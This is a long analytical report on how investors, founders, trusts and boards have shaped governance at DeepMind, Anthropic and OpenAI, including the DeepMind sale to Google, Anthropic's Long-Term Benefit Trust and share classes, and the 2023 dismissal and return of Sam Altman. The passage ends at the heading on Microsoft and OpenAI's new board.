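A DeepMind spokesperson told the reporters behind the Pulse article that the founders "always held a board majority". By head count they did not always have one, since Hassabis was one of three directors for most of 2011 and the founders held three of six seats in the last seven months before the sale. The spokesperson may still have been right about votes, because a British company's articles of association can give some directors extra votes or give the chair a casting vote.

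On such a board, Tallinn could question research plans early and vote on budgets and new share issues. He could not stop anything the founders agreed on, even with Nosek's support. His duty to the company also meant that he was not free to use his seat to slow its research.

Tallinn's board seat was out of proportion to his holding. An investor with 1% of a listed company, even a very large one, seldom gets a seat on the board. Tallinn got his because he invested during a funding round and the company was small. Semafor describes his motives at length but mentions no decision at DeepMind that he changed, so the best-supported claim is that the seat gave him information and a chance to be heard.

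### How the founders bargained with Google

An online *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, recounts that Musk boasted about his DeepMind stake to Google co-founder Larry Page, which possibly prompted Google's interest. Musk then tried to buy the company himself, but DeepMind turned him down. Facebook offered more than Google, but Hassabis refused because Mark Zuckerberg did not seem to him to understand that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing.

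DeepMind rejected Facebook's offer even though every shareholder would have earned more from it and the investors together held more shares than the founders. Either the investors agreed with Hassabis or they could not sensibly overrule him. DeepMind's main asset was its staff of fewer than 100 people, and a buyer that lost the founders would have had little to show for $600 million. In 2015, after the sale to Google, staff costs accounted for £44.3 million of DeepMind's £54.3 million loss.

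The founders used this position to ask for a safety and ethics board, which Google agreed to set up. Hassabis said soon afterwards that the terms also ruled out military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology. In 2019 the journalist Hal Hodson reported in *1843* magazine that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave the ethics board control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind created. AGI here means a system able to match people across most kinds of intellectual work. On paper this was a remarkable concession, because Google was buying a laboratory whose most valuable possible product it might not control.

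Outside investors had less leverage, and how much they had depended on the size of their holdings. English company law requires a 75% majority to change a company's articles, so anyone with more than 25% of the votes can block a change. Founders Fund held more than 25% if its shares carried ordinary votes, and so could have obstructed a sale that needed new articles. Companies House filings show that shareholders had to approve a change in the rights attached to some shares in December 2013, then a series of resolutions in January.

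A holder of 1% has no such block. If a buyer makes a formal takeover offer and reaches 90% of the shares, the law lets it compel the remaining shareholders to sell on the same terms. Venture-backed companies usually go further, with a "drag-along" clause in their articles that lets a majority force everyone else to join a sale. As a party to the sale contract, Tallinn or Musk could still have asked for a legally enforceable promise, or for reports from the safety board after the deal closed. Google would not have had to agree, and a seller who sued years later would have struggled to show a financial loss.

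Founders Fund held enough shares to make the sale difficult, and at a price of $600 million it stood to receive about $164 million. Tallinn cared about the danger from AI, but his 1% stake was worth about $6 million. Accounts of the sale credit the founders with the safety board.

On 24 January 2014 all six directors, including the founders, left DeepMind's legal board, and Google's nominees replaced them. The new safety board was a separate body with no seats on the legal board. DeepMind Technologies Limited now has two directors, an attorney at Google's California headquarters and an executive in Dublin. From that day the only people with a strong reason to hold Google to its promise were the founders, who had become Google employees.

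### One meeting

The safety board met in 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, attended, and DeepMind presented its plans.

Musk had by then quarrelled with Page, who thought it "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity. In December 2015 Musk and Hoffman were among the backers of a new laboratory, OpenAI. Hassabis had hoped to manage the risks by gathering the best researchers in one team, sometimes likened to the Manhattan Project, but OpenAI was a well-funded competitor and ended that hope. The *Book review* quotes Mallaby as writing that Hassabis was angry because DeepMind had invited Musk and Hoffman in good faith and they had then used what they heard.

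Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who left DeepMind in October 2026, has said that the safety board met once, informally, and was effectively dead afterward. One weakness of its design was that the people who know enough about AI to supervise a laboratory, and who are rich or prominent enough to be independent of its owner, are also the people best placed to start a competitor. Also, no member's job depended on the board continuing to meet, so nobody outside Google had much reason to complain when it stopped.

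### Project Mario

With the board gone, the founders sought some independence another way, spending years negotiating with Google for their own legal structure. Mallaby recounts this effort under the name Project Mario. According to a May 2021 *Wall Street Journal* report, one idea was to adopt a legal form used by non-profit groups. The founders reasoned that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build.

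Google refused. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the talks were over and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. This board replaced the arrangement in the 2014 agreement, which had put outsiders between Google and DeepMind's most dangerous technology.

DeepMind's bargaining power had shrunk since the sale. In 2014 the founders could choose among several bidders, but by 2021 Google owned the company, its research and its computers, and the founders' only real threat was to resign. They also needed Google's money. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which draws on Mallaby's book, describes the sale as giving DeepMind the one thing that OpenAI and Anthropic still lack, a parent with enormous cash flow. If DeepMind had left Google, it would have had to raise billions elsewhere.

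Hassabis decided to put his energy into building trust with Google's leaders instead of bargaining, and has said that "safety isn't about governance structures". There is a reasonable case for this, because formal rights had not saved the safety board, and a trusted executive inside Google might stop a bad decision that an outside panel would never hear about. But such trust depends on particular people, and it weakens when they change jobs or when their superiors want something badly enough.

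### DeepMind inside Google in 2026

Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, in 2023. The combined unit, Google DeepMind, makes the Gemini models, which puts it at the centre of Google's business. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become the unit's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist (Nolan 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and reports to Sundar Pichai, who runs Google. Several engineers fear that the old firewall between DeepMind and its parent is breaking down. Google disputes this and says the unit keeps its research autonomy (Nolan 2026, *Google’s DeepMind is having an identity crisis*).

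Google's decisions on military use suggest that little of the 2014 bargain is left. Google published AI principles in 2018 that excluded weapons and surveillance, then dropped those exclusions in 2025 in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. In April 2026 it announced a contract for classified work with the Pentagon. On 1 May the US Department of War named Google among eight companies with agreements to put AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

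*我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a BBC investigation, reports that the contract allows "any lawful government purpose" and also provides that the Pentagon should not use the models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. The clause permits both uses if somebody judges the oversight to be "appropriate". Kirsch told the BBC that Google seems to have no power to veto what the Pentagon does with its AI and little knowledge of how it is deployed. He also thought Google's governance was too weak for the safe development of superintelligence, a concern much closer to what the safety board was meant to deal with.

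Staff tried to stop the deal. *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, by the safety researcher Alex Turner, describes his petition to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, which more than 250 colleagues signed. Turner also proposed a body to review military uses, in effect a narrower version of the board that Google had promised twelve years earlier. He wrote to Hassabis, who told him to send the proposal to two senior policy staff. Turner says nobody had evaluated it by the time Google signed the deal.

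Around 600 Google employees reportedly opposed the agreement (Kanchwala, 2026, *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*). Fortune reported that DeepMind's British staff voted in May to form a union. Turner resigned, and Kirsch and the research engineer Sofia Liguori followed in October. Liguori had joined to work on electricity grids and also objected to Google's contract with Israel (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

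Hassabis maintains that the principles have not changed. Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts through a consistent process that includes its AI principles and acceptable-use policy. Both statements refer to the current principles, which no longer contain the 2018 exclusions. Neither addresses the complaint that the terms of the sale once ruled out all military work.

Dean left in August to help found Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation. He told the *New York Times* that being outside a public company lets the team make decisions that are not purely in its financial interest. Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply Discovery Loop's computing power, so the company starts with some of the dependence that weakened DeepMind's bargaining position.

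### What was left of the investors' influence

The investors' formal rights ended when Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Tallinn, who had been a director for 25 months, no longer had shares to vote, access to company papers or standing to complain when the safety board stopped meeting. Musk had a say for about another year because DeepMind invited him to join that board, and he used what he learned to help start a competitor. His investment probably had a larger effect on AI than Tallinn's, because it caught Page's attention and then added to Musk's own alarm about Google. Neither effect seems to have made AI safer.

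The founders' influence lasted longer than the investors' because it came from Google's need to keep them. For that reason, Google agreed to the safety board and the ban on military use, and went on negotiating with the founders for years. Their power declined as Google's other researchers caught up, the laboratory's costs rose, and DeepMind's work became too important for Google to let the laboratory go.

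Tallinn might still have had an indirect influence, since a director who raised the dangers of AI at every meeting could have strengthened the founders' resolve to demand a safety board. Nothing in the public record rules this out. But the founders hardly needed persuading. In June 2011, six months before Tallinn joined the board, Legg told an interviewer that he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century. He would probably have asked Google for protection whoever his investors were.

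More careful investors could have tried to secure a right that survived the sale, such as a veto held by an outside body that Google could not dissolve. They would have needed to insist on it before the founders signed, and to persuade Founders Fund, the only outside shareholder with enough votes to obstruct a deal. Tallinn later invested in Anthropic, and has since concluded that the strategy failed.

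## Anthropic's early investors and its governing trust

Jaan Tallinn, who had lost his seat on DeepMind's board when Google bought the company, led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, which raised $124 million. Anthropic's founders had recently left OpenAI, partly because they thought it gave safety too little attention, according to people who spoke to Semafor. The round put a director Tallinn trusted on Anthropic's board, and the deal documents contained the first version of the trust that now elects most of the company's directors.

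### Tallinn's reasons and doubts

Tallinn met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation. While Amodei worked at OpenAI, Tallinn met him and his colleagues regularly and offered to pay for safety research there, but never put money into OpenAI. When Tallinn heard that Amodei was leaving to start a company, he contacted him immediately.

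His aim, as at DeepMind, was to displace investors who did not care about the danger. But he told Semafor that while he liked the idea of a laboratory focused on safety, he also saw it as "proliferation", because another competitor might speed up the whole field.

The other backers of the first round included the Center for Emerging Risk Research, and most of the next round came from Sam Bankman-Fried, who also gave money to reduce the risks of AI. So Tallinn may have taken the place of investors who shared his worries or, if nobody else would have invested, helped to create a new rival to OpenAI and DeepMind.

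### Luke Muehlhauser's seat

Tallinn did not want to be a director this time. He wanted "a good representative of the things that I'm worried about" and argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI. Muehlhauser worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that follows the principles of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Semafor does not mention Tallinn having a right to observe board meetings, so on its account he was represented there only through Muehlhauser.

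This gave Tallinn less control than it might seem. He could not instruct Muehlhauser, who owed his duty to the company, and he could not count on choosing the next director. By mid-2024, the right to choose most directors was passing to Anthropic's trust. Muehlhauser had left by then, and Stein-Perlman (2024) complained in the discussion of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that the trust had not elected anyone to fill his seat.

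It is hard to tell whether Muehlhauser changed any decision. Tallinn said that Anthropic could have released its chatbot Claude much earlier but waited to deal with safety concerns. That delay is the most likely example of the early investors' influence, but Tallinn credited the company with it, and founders who had left OpenAI over safety might well have waited anyway.

### The investors who followed

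The table gives the main early funding rounds and the stock market listing. The early figures come from a list a reader posted under Stein-Perlman's article, and the last row comes from Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

| When | Amount | Investors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | $124 million | Tallinn, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and others |
| 2022 | $580 million | Sam Bankman-Fried and colleagues |
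| May 2023 | $450 million | Google, Salesforce and others |
| August 2023 | $100 million | Two Asian telecoms companies |
| September 2023 to November 2024 | $8 billion | Amazon |
| November 2026 | Nearly $120 billion | The public, plus seven companies that bought $26 billion of shares privately |

Anthropic raised more private rounds between Amazon's investment and the listing. By Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion as of October 2026, and Tallinn's round was less than 0.1% of that.

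Buying shares to keep them from careless owners works only if the investor can hold on to them. Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. In 2024 the managers of its bankruptcy sold its stake in Anthropic, by then roughly 8%, to repay customers and other creditors. They had no reason to ask whether the buyers cared about AI safety.

### "Plan A failed"

By 2023 Tallinn had invested more than $100 million in more than 100 start-ups, and he told Semafor that his strategy had not worked: "Plan A failed." The immediate cause was an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, asking AI developers to pause for six months. Anthropic and the other laboratories he had backed did not sign, and he complained that people who worried in private were avoiding any public action on the problem. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said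 that company policy is not to sign petitions.

A refusal to sign a letter is weak evidence about how a company handles risk, and Tallinn still thought Anthropic far more careful than any other laboratory he had seen. He objected that Anthropic, though careful, was building something too dangerous for anyone to build, in a race it could not stop alone. He had come to favour a government limit on the computing power developers may use to train a model. He may therefore have helped to produce a safer company without reducing the danger to the world.

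Anthropic's prospectus gives some support to this view. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic commits to letting outside evaluators work inside the company but would deliberately slow development only when the rest of the industry did too.

### How the trust works

Only shareholders have the right to elect, remove and sue directors, which gives directors a strong incentive to put shareholders' financial interests first. Anthropic argued in 2023 that this arrangement is a poor fit for AI, which may affect huge numbers of people who have no contract with the company. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic may weigh those people's interests, but its legal form does not make directors accountable to them. The company created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to make directors accountable to a different kind of shareholder.

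The first version of the trust, a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", appeared in the documents for the 2021 round, though it was not due to elect a director until 2023. Anthropic says it has been working on the idea since it was founded, so the committee may have come more from the founders than from Tallinn.

1. The trust's Class T shares let it elect and remove a set number of directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, who designed the arrangement as Anthropic's outside lawyers, explain that the number was to rise from one of five directors to two and then three, as time passed or the company raised more money.

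2. The company chose the initial five trustees, and trustees now choose their successors, as the directors of many hospitals do. They serve one-year terms and must consult the company's directors and chief executive about new appointments.

3. Anthropic must warn the trust before certain major steps. Under the 2024 charter, one of these was a sale or transfer of shares with half or more of the votes, which required five days' notice. By October 2026 the list included the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous reading of the charter.

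4. Trustees can ask the company for information. It may refuse, for example to protect customers' confidential data or to avoid plainly unreasonable expense.

The last increase in the trust's power, the right to a board majority, was due on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board found that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. It took effect in November 2024, which implies that the company passed $6 billion around March 2024, when Amazon invested another $2.75 billion. Amazon's money therefore seems to have brought this right forward by two and a half years.

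Anthropic did not expect the trust to intervene in ordinary business. One example it gave of the trust's work was making sure that leaders have reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, even if a rival gets to market first.

### The clause that lets shareholders change the trust

The trustees can change the trust by agreement with the shareholders. Until the trustees could elect a majority of the board, they could also do so by agreement with the directors. Shareholders can act without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority of them agree, though Anthropic did not publish the size of that majority. It called this power a "failsafe", saying it should be possible to correct an untested structure. Stein-Perlman obtained the charter from the state of Delaware in June 2024 and found two ways for shareholders to change the trust without the trustees. One requires separate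 majorities of three groups, and the other requires a single large majority of all the votes, excluding the trust's own shares and non-voting stock.

| Whose votes | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate majorities: founders | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| Separate majorities: investors in the 2021 round | More than 50% | At least 50% |
| Separate majorities: other investors with voting preferred shares | More than 50% | At least 75% |
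| Single majority: all votes together | At least 75% | At least 85% |

The investors in Tallinn's round therefore had a joint veto over the first route, long after later investments had far exceeded theirs. A single majority of 75%, later 85%, could still bypass them.

A change to the charter also needed the support of at least 75% of the directors, which meant four on a board of five. Once the trust had elected three of the five, a change that weakened it would have needed votes from at least two of the directors it had elected. This protected the trust from a hostile change to the charter, but the trust also has its own separate agreement, whose terms were secret in 2024.

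### Whether the trust was powerless

Before he saw the charter, Stein-Perlman had argued on his website, AI Lab Watch, that the trust might be unable to do anything that shareholders disliked. A few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might be able to assemble the necessary majority, and that possibility alone could deter trustees from using their powers. He thought that Anthropic would have published the details if they had been reassuring. He also worried that some shareholders could control the trust through a clause that lets them enforce it in court.

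The charter made him less worried. An adviser told him that the enforcement clause is normal in Delaware and matters only if the trustees break the trust's rules, though he had not verified this. After studying the ownership, he tentatively called the thresholds "super reasonable". The fear about Amazon and Google has also weakened, because by the time of the listing both held non-voting shares, and the separate-majorities route required the founders' agreement.

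Another answer is that investors' power to end the trust is a strength. Fortune (2026) described a paper that compared Anthropic with OpenAI and concluded that Anthropic's structure was the better model, with investors' ability to terminate the trust, a "kill switch", as the key difference. The argument for such a switch is sensible, since trustees who answer to nobody could be wrong or captured. But investors could also use it against trustees who are right when their decisions cost investors money.

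The complaint about secrecy lasted longer. loops found no clause in the September 2026 charter that let shareholders override the trust, and inferred that any such power must be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished in early October. A separate voting agreement might also restrict the trust's choice of directors. Because that agreement was unpublished too, outsiders could not rule out a weakness in either document.

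### How the trustees have used their power

A commenter on the AI Lab Watch article pointed out that few boards work well, however good their design, and that outsiders should expect little until they see evidence. The trust's record is short and includes long delays. It was due to elect its first director in autumn 2023, but Anthropic did not announce its choice, the software executive Jay Kreps, until May 2024. From November 2024 the trust could fill three of the five seats. In January 2026, when its chair, Neil Buddy Shah, praised two departing trustees for helping to appoint directors, he named only two directors, Kreps and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix (Anthropic (2026)). The trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, in April 2026. Kreps resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in late October.

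The trustees have changed even more. Of the first five, only Shah, who runs a global health charity, remained in October 2026. Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on how to keep AI systems under control, left in April 2024 and is now a director of the OpenAI Foundation. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, joined in January 2026 and had left by October. Lichtenberg lists the other trustees in October as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, with one seat vacant.

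These are distinguished people, but none made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz concluded that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The law professor Kevin Frazier called the arrangement one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance, and he told Stokel-Walker that it was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

### The founders' votes after the listing

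The trust gained the right to elect four of seven directors in February 2026 and kept it when Anthropic went public in November. Before the listing, holders of common stock elected two of the other three directors, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and investors with preferred shares elected the third, Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital. Now a general vote elects all three, so the founders choose them through their Class F share. Outside investors have lost the one seat they used to fill, and none of the five new share classes gives the investors of 2021 a separate vote.

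The share belongs to a company whose members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. An eighth co-founder, Ben Mann, is not a member (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*). The members decide by majority, so four of them can settle any general vote.

Seven people cannot tie on a yes-or-no question, so the Class F votes will follow the split among Class A shares only if someone abstains or leaves the group. A public shareholder's vote could then matter, though the founders' own Class A shares, about 240 million each, would also count in the split.

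The founders keep this power however many shares they sell or give away, and new shares do not dilute it. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares, and Lichtenberg calculates that they could part with 98% and still have a say in the controlling vote. Their power ends only after the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Class A shareholders would then elect the three directors and the trust would keep its four, so Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone.

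### Who can outvote whom

Anthropic's employees share some control with the founders and the trust. When the trust appoints its "designated" director, one of the four it chooses, or removes that person without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described a plan for employees' Class E shares to act as a tie-breaker on some issues.

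| Decision | Who decides | Who can change the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General shareholder votes | Four of the seven founders | Class A holders, if the founders reach no majority |
| Three of seven directors | Four of the seven founders | Class A holders, in the same case |
| Three more directors | The trust | Nobody, by an ordinary vote |
| The designated director | The trust | The nominating committee and then employees |
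| Choice of trustees | The existing trustees | Nobody, but they must notify the nominating committee |

Anthropic's trust can stop company decisions, as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes, but only indirectly. The prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. If the trustees believed a new model was too dangerous to release and the chief executive disagreed, they would have to persuade the directors they had elected. Four directors' votes are enough to stop a release or replace the chief executive, even if the founders' three directors all object.

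But those four owe their duty to the company and may disagree with the trust. The trustees can usually replace one who does, but if it is the designated director, the committee can refuse the removal. If it refuses, the employees must choose between the trust and the executives they work for. Most employees probably own shares that would lose value if the company held back a profitable model. OpenAI's employees backed Sam Altman against the board in 2023. Anthropic's staff might side with the trust because they joined a company that advertises its concern for safety, but nobody has tested this.

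An empty board seat weakens the trust even without a dispute. For at least five months in 2026, while Kreps's seat was vacant, the trust had elected only three of the six sitting directors, although it was entitled to elect a majority of the board. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest.

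### Amazon, Google and the owners without votes

The largest outside investors have almost no say through their shares. Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the listing and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner. Together they own more than the seven founders, who have about a tenth, but Amazon and Google hold only non-voting Class N shares. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners also received Class N shares when they bought a combined $26 billion of stock alongside the public offering.

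This formally keeps commercial partners out of decisions about safety. However, five of the seven sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners, and their contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Anthropic had about $900 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. A supplier that wanted to influence Anthropic would have more leverage through its contract than through its shares. Zinner notes that the existence of these contractual rights does not show that any supplier has used them to influence Anthropic.

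These commitments are also a reason to doubt that the trust could easily slow the company down, because the company would still have to pay for the computers if four directors voted to delay a model.

### What a public shareholder can still do

Members of the public who buy Class A shares because they worry about catastrophic risk can expect to lose any vote the founders oppose. But the listing made it easier to learn how the board handles risk and to sue the board.

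Delaware law lets a shareholder with a proper purpose ask to inspect certain company records, including board minutes. These records could show whether directors saw safety test results before a release. A public benefit corporation must also report to shareholders at least every two years on how well it has served its stated purpose.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against other interests, so members of the public cannot sue even if a decision harms them. Under section 367 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%.

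At Anthropic's offer price of $83, a $2 million holding is about 24,100 shares, while two per cent of the company would cost roughly $28 billion. Only a few of the largest investors could have met the threshold before the listing, but now a small foundation or a handful of wealthy individuals can.

Winning in court is much harder. A director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed and disinterested, and some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Owning shares in the company does not by itself create a conflict of interest for this purpose. If the board read a report on a model's dangers, discussed it and approved the release, a court would probably not intervene, even if most experts thought the decision reckless. The shareholders would have a better case if the directors had approved the release without looking at any safety evidence. Even then, the directors would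 be unlikely to owe damages, so the most shareholders could realistically win is a court order or a settlement that changes how the board works.

The duty to balance binds only the directors, so if executives make a release decision without a board vote, shareholders might have to argue that the board failed to supervise the executives. That argument would require evidence from inside the company.

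The wording of Anthropic's purpose does not help much either. Willison (2026) found that the 2021 charter described developing AI for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and that later versions referred to humanity's "long term benefit". Executives could plausibly defend either a release or a delay as serving that long-term benefit. An investor who cares only about returns could use the same section to sue over a delay, arguing that the board gave too little weight to shareholders' financial interests.

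Some shareholders may also be able to sue over the trust. Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the trust agreement lets groups of shareholders enforce it if they have held a large enough stake for long enough, but did not give either threshold. Stein-Perlman had feared that profit-minded investors would use the clause to control the trustees. Investors worried about safety could in principle use it if the trustees neglected their purpose, for example by leaving seats on Anthropic's board empty for years.

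## Investors and the OpenAI board

In 2017 a charity worried about catastrophic risk gave OpenAI money and received a seat on its board. In 2023 commercial investors, who had no board seats, helped reverse the board's dismissal of the chief executive, Sam Altman.

### A board seat and a $30 million grant

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with no shares to sell. It asked Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with a larger proposal. In March 2017 the grant-maker recommended giving OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. Under the proposal, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance jointly with one other director.

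Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that it funded OpenAI because it thought only OpenAI and DeepMind combined leading research, top staff and an explicit aim of building transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world profoundly. It expected more benefit from working closely with one of them than from the money itself, because the partnership would teach it about the field, introduce it to leading researchers and make work on AI risk more respectable. Open Philanthropy also thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that worked only on risk.

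Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely because it thought keeping some breakthroughs secure might be safer. It thought OpenAI had since moved towards this view.

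The grant drew criticism at once. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money did not matter much to OpenAI, then OpenAI gained the endorsement of a funder known for caring about AI risk. If the money did matter, it helped OpenAI build powerful AI sooner. A funder in this position needs the board seat to be valuable enough to justify whichever of these effects its grant has.

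Open Philanthropy planned to judge the partnership partly by whether it had concretely changed what OpenAI did. Outsiders can't easily check this because directors owe the organisation confidentiality. The arrangement also had a weakness, which Open Philanthropy disclosed at the start. Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario and Paul Christiano, both of whom worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. After the Amodeis left to start Anthropic, Karnofsky resigned from OpenAI's board, citing the potential conflict. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* dates his resignation to autumn 2021.

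Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board on 8 September 2021. Her duty was to OpenAI's mission, and she did not represent Open Philanthropy. She was one of the directors who later dismissed Altman, so Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI may have had its largest effect through someone who joined the board after the money had run out.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI created a commercial subsidiary in 2019 to raise money for computing power, and the non-profit's board kept control of it. Microsoft invested in 2019, 2021 and 2023, committing $13 billion in total, but received no board seat.

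On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors voted to dismiss Altman: Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Sutskever had written the others a report accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating conditions that were bad for developing AGI safely, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). One of the board's complaints concerned a safety committee that OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts that Altman told the directors the committee had approved three changes to GPT-4, and that Toner later learned it had approved only one.

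The table draws on Raconteur's timeline, Mollman's *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman's return* (2023), and Luciano-Adams's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (2026).

| Date | Investors | Board and staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 November | Microsoft hears of the dismissal shortly after it happens | Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigns, as do three senior researchers |
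| 18 November | Microsoft, Thrive Capital, Sequoia Capital and Tiger Global press for Altman's return | Mira Murati, the technology chief, is interim chief executive |
| 19 November | Investors look for new directors to replace the board | Sutskever says Altman will not return, and more staff leave |
| 20 November | Microsoft says it is hiring Altman and Brockman and offers jobs to other staff | The board names a new interim chief, Emmett Shear, and almost all of about 770 employees threaten to leave |
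| 21 November | Microsoft executives discuss candidates for a new board with Altman | The directors agree to bring Altman back |

### What the investors could do without votes

Microsoft's greatest source of power was OpenAI's dependence on it. Microsoft supplied the computers that ran OpenAI's models and had not yet delivered all the money it had promised. Mollman wrote at the time that OpenAI might not survive without Microsoft's support. Microsoft also held a licence to OpenAI's technology and a right to take part in "major decisions" that affected its sales of that technology. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in 2026 that Microsoft would still have had a position in the technology if OpenAI had collapsed, so the non-profit had more to lose from a collapse than its largest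 investor did.

The venture investors had a different source of leverage, a planned purchase of employees' shares. Thrive was preparing to lead the purchase, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The dismissal put the deal in doubt, and many employees risked losing the chance to sell their shares.

Microsoft then offered those employees jobs. Its lawyers had begun drawing up papers for a new company by 18 November, and Nadella estimated the cost of hiring OpenAI's staff at close to $25 billion, according to The American Bazaar. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus" for the directors because it made the threat of a mass departure much more credible.

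Nadella said staff were already planning to leave and he wanted to stop rivals from recruiting them. The order of events partly supports him, since Brockman and the researchers resigned before Microsoft offered anyone a job. The investors had been pressing the board for two days when it appointed Shear, which suggests their pressure alone was not enough. The board gave way only after nearly the whole staff threatened to leave. Sutskever testified that he changed his mind because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI.

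The employees therefore seem to have been the more important cause. Microsoft could not have hired people who wanted to stay, but its offer let them move together to a company with the computers and licence they needed to continue their work. Because the offer and the staff's threat came on the same day, nobody can say whether the board would have resisted either one alone.

### How the board handled the dismissal

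Critics of the board think it lost mainly through its own mistakes. Nadella called the episode "amateur city" and testified that the directors never told him exactly why they had acted. Their public statement faulted Altman only for not being "consistently candid". *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* reports that the board did not notify investors other than Microsoft, and that OpenAI's managers learned of the decision from the public announcement. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, then wrote to staff that the dismissal was not a response to malfeasance or to the company's safety practices, so employees who cared about safety had little reason to side with the board.

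Sutskever has accepted some of this criticism. Under oath in October 2025, he said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced, and that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Much of the evidence in his report came from Murati, and he did not check it with several of the other people it mentioned.

The directors had a reason for secrecy. Sutskever feared that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would find a way to make them disappear, and consulting investors and senior staff beforehand would have risked alerting him. But that fear does not explain why the board gave so little evidence after the vote, when it needed employees to believe it.

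A better-prepared board might well have kept more of the staff, but it would still have depended on Microsoft's computers, and the share sale would still have given employees a reason to want a quick settlement. The case is also an imperfect test of whether investors will overrule a board on safety, because the directors had lost confidence in the chief executive and were not blocking the release of a dangerous model. Stokel-Walker notes that the independent review that followed also found a breakdown in trust.

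### Microsoft and the new board

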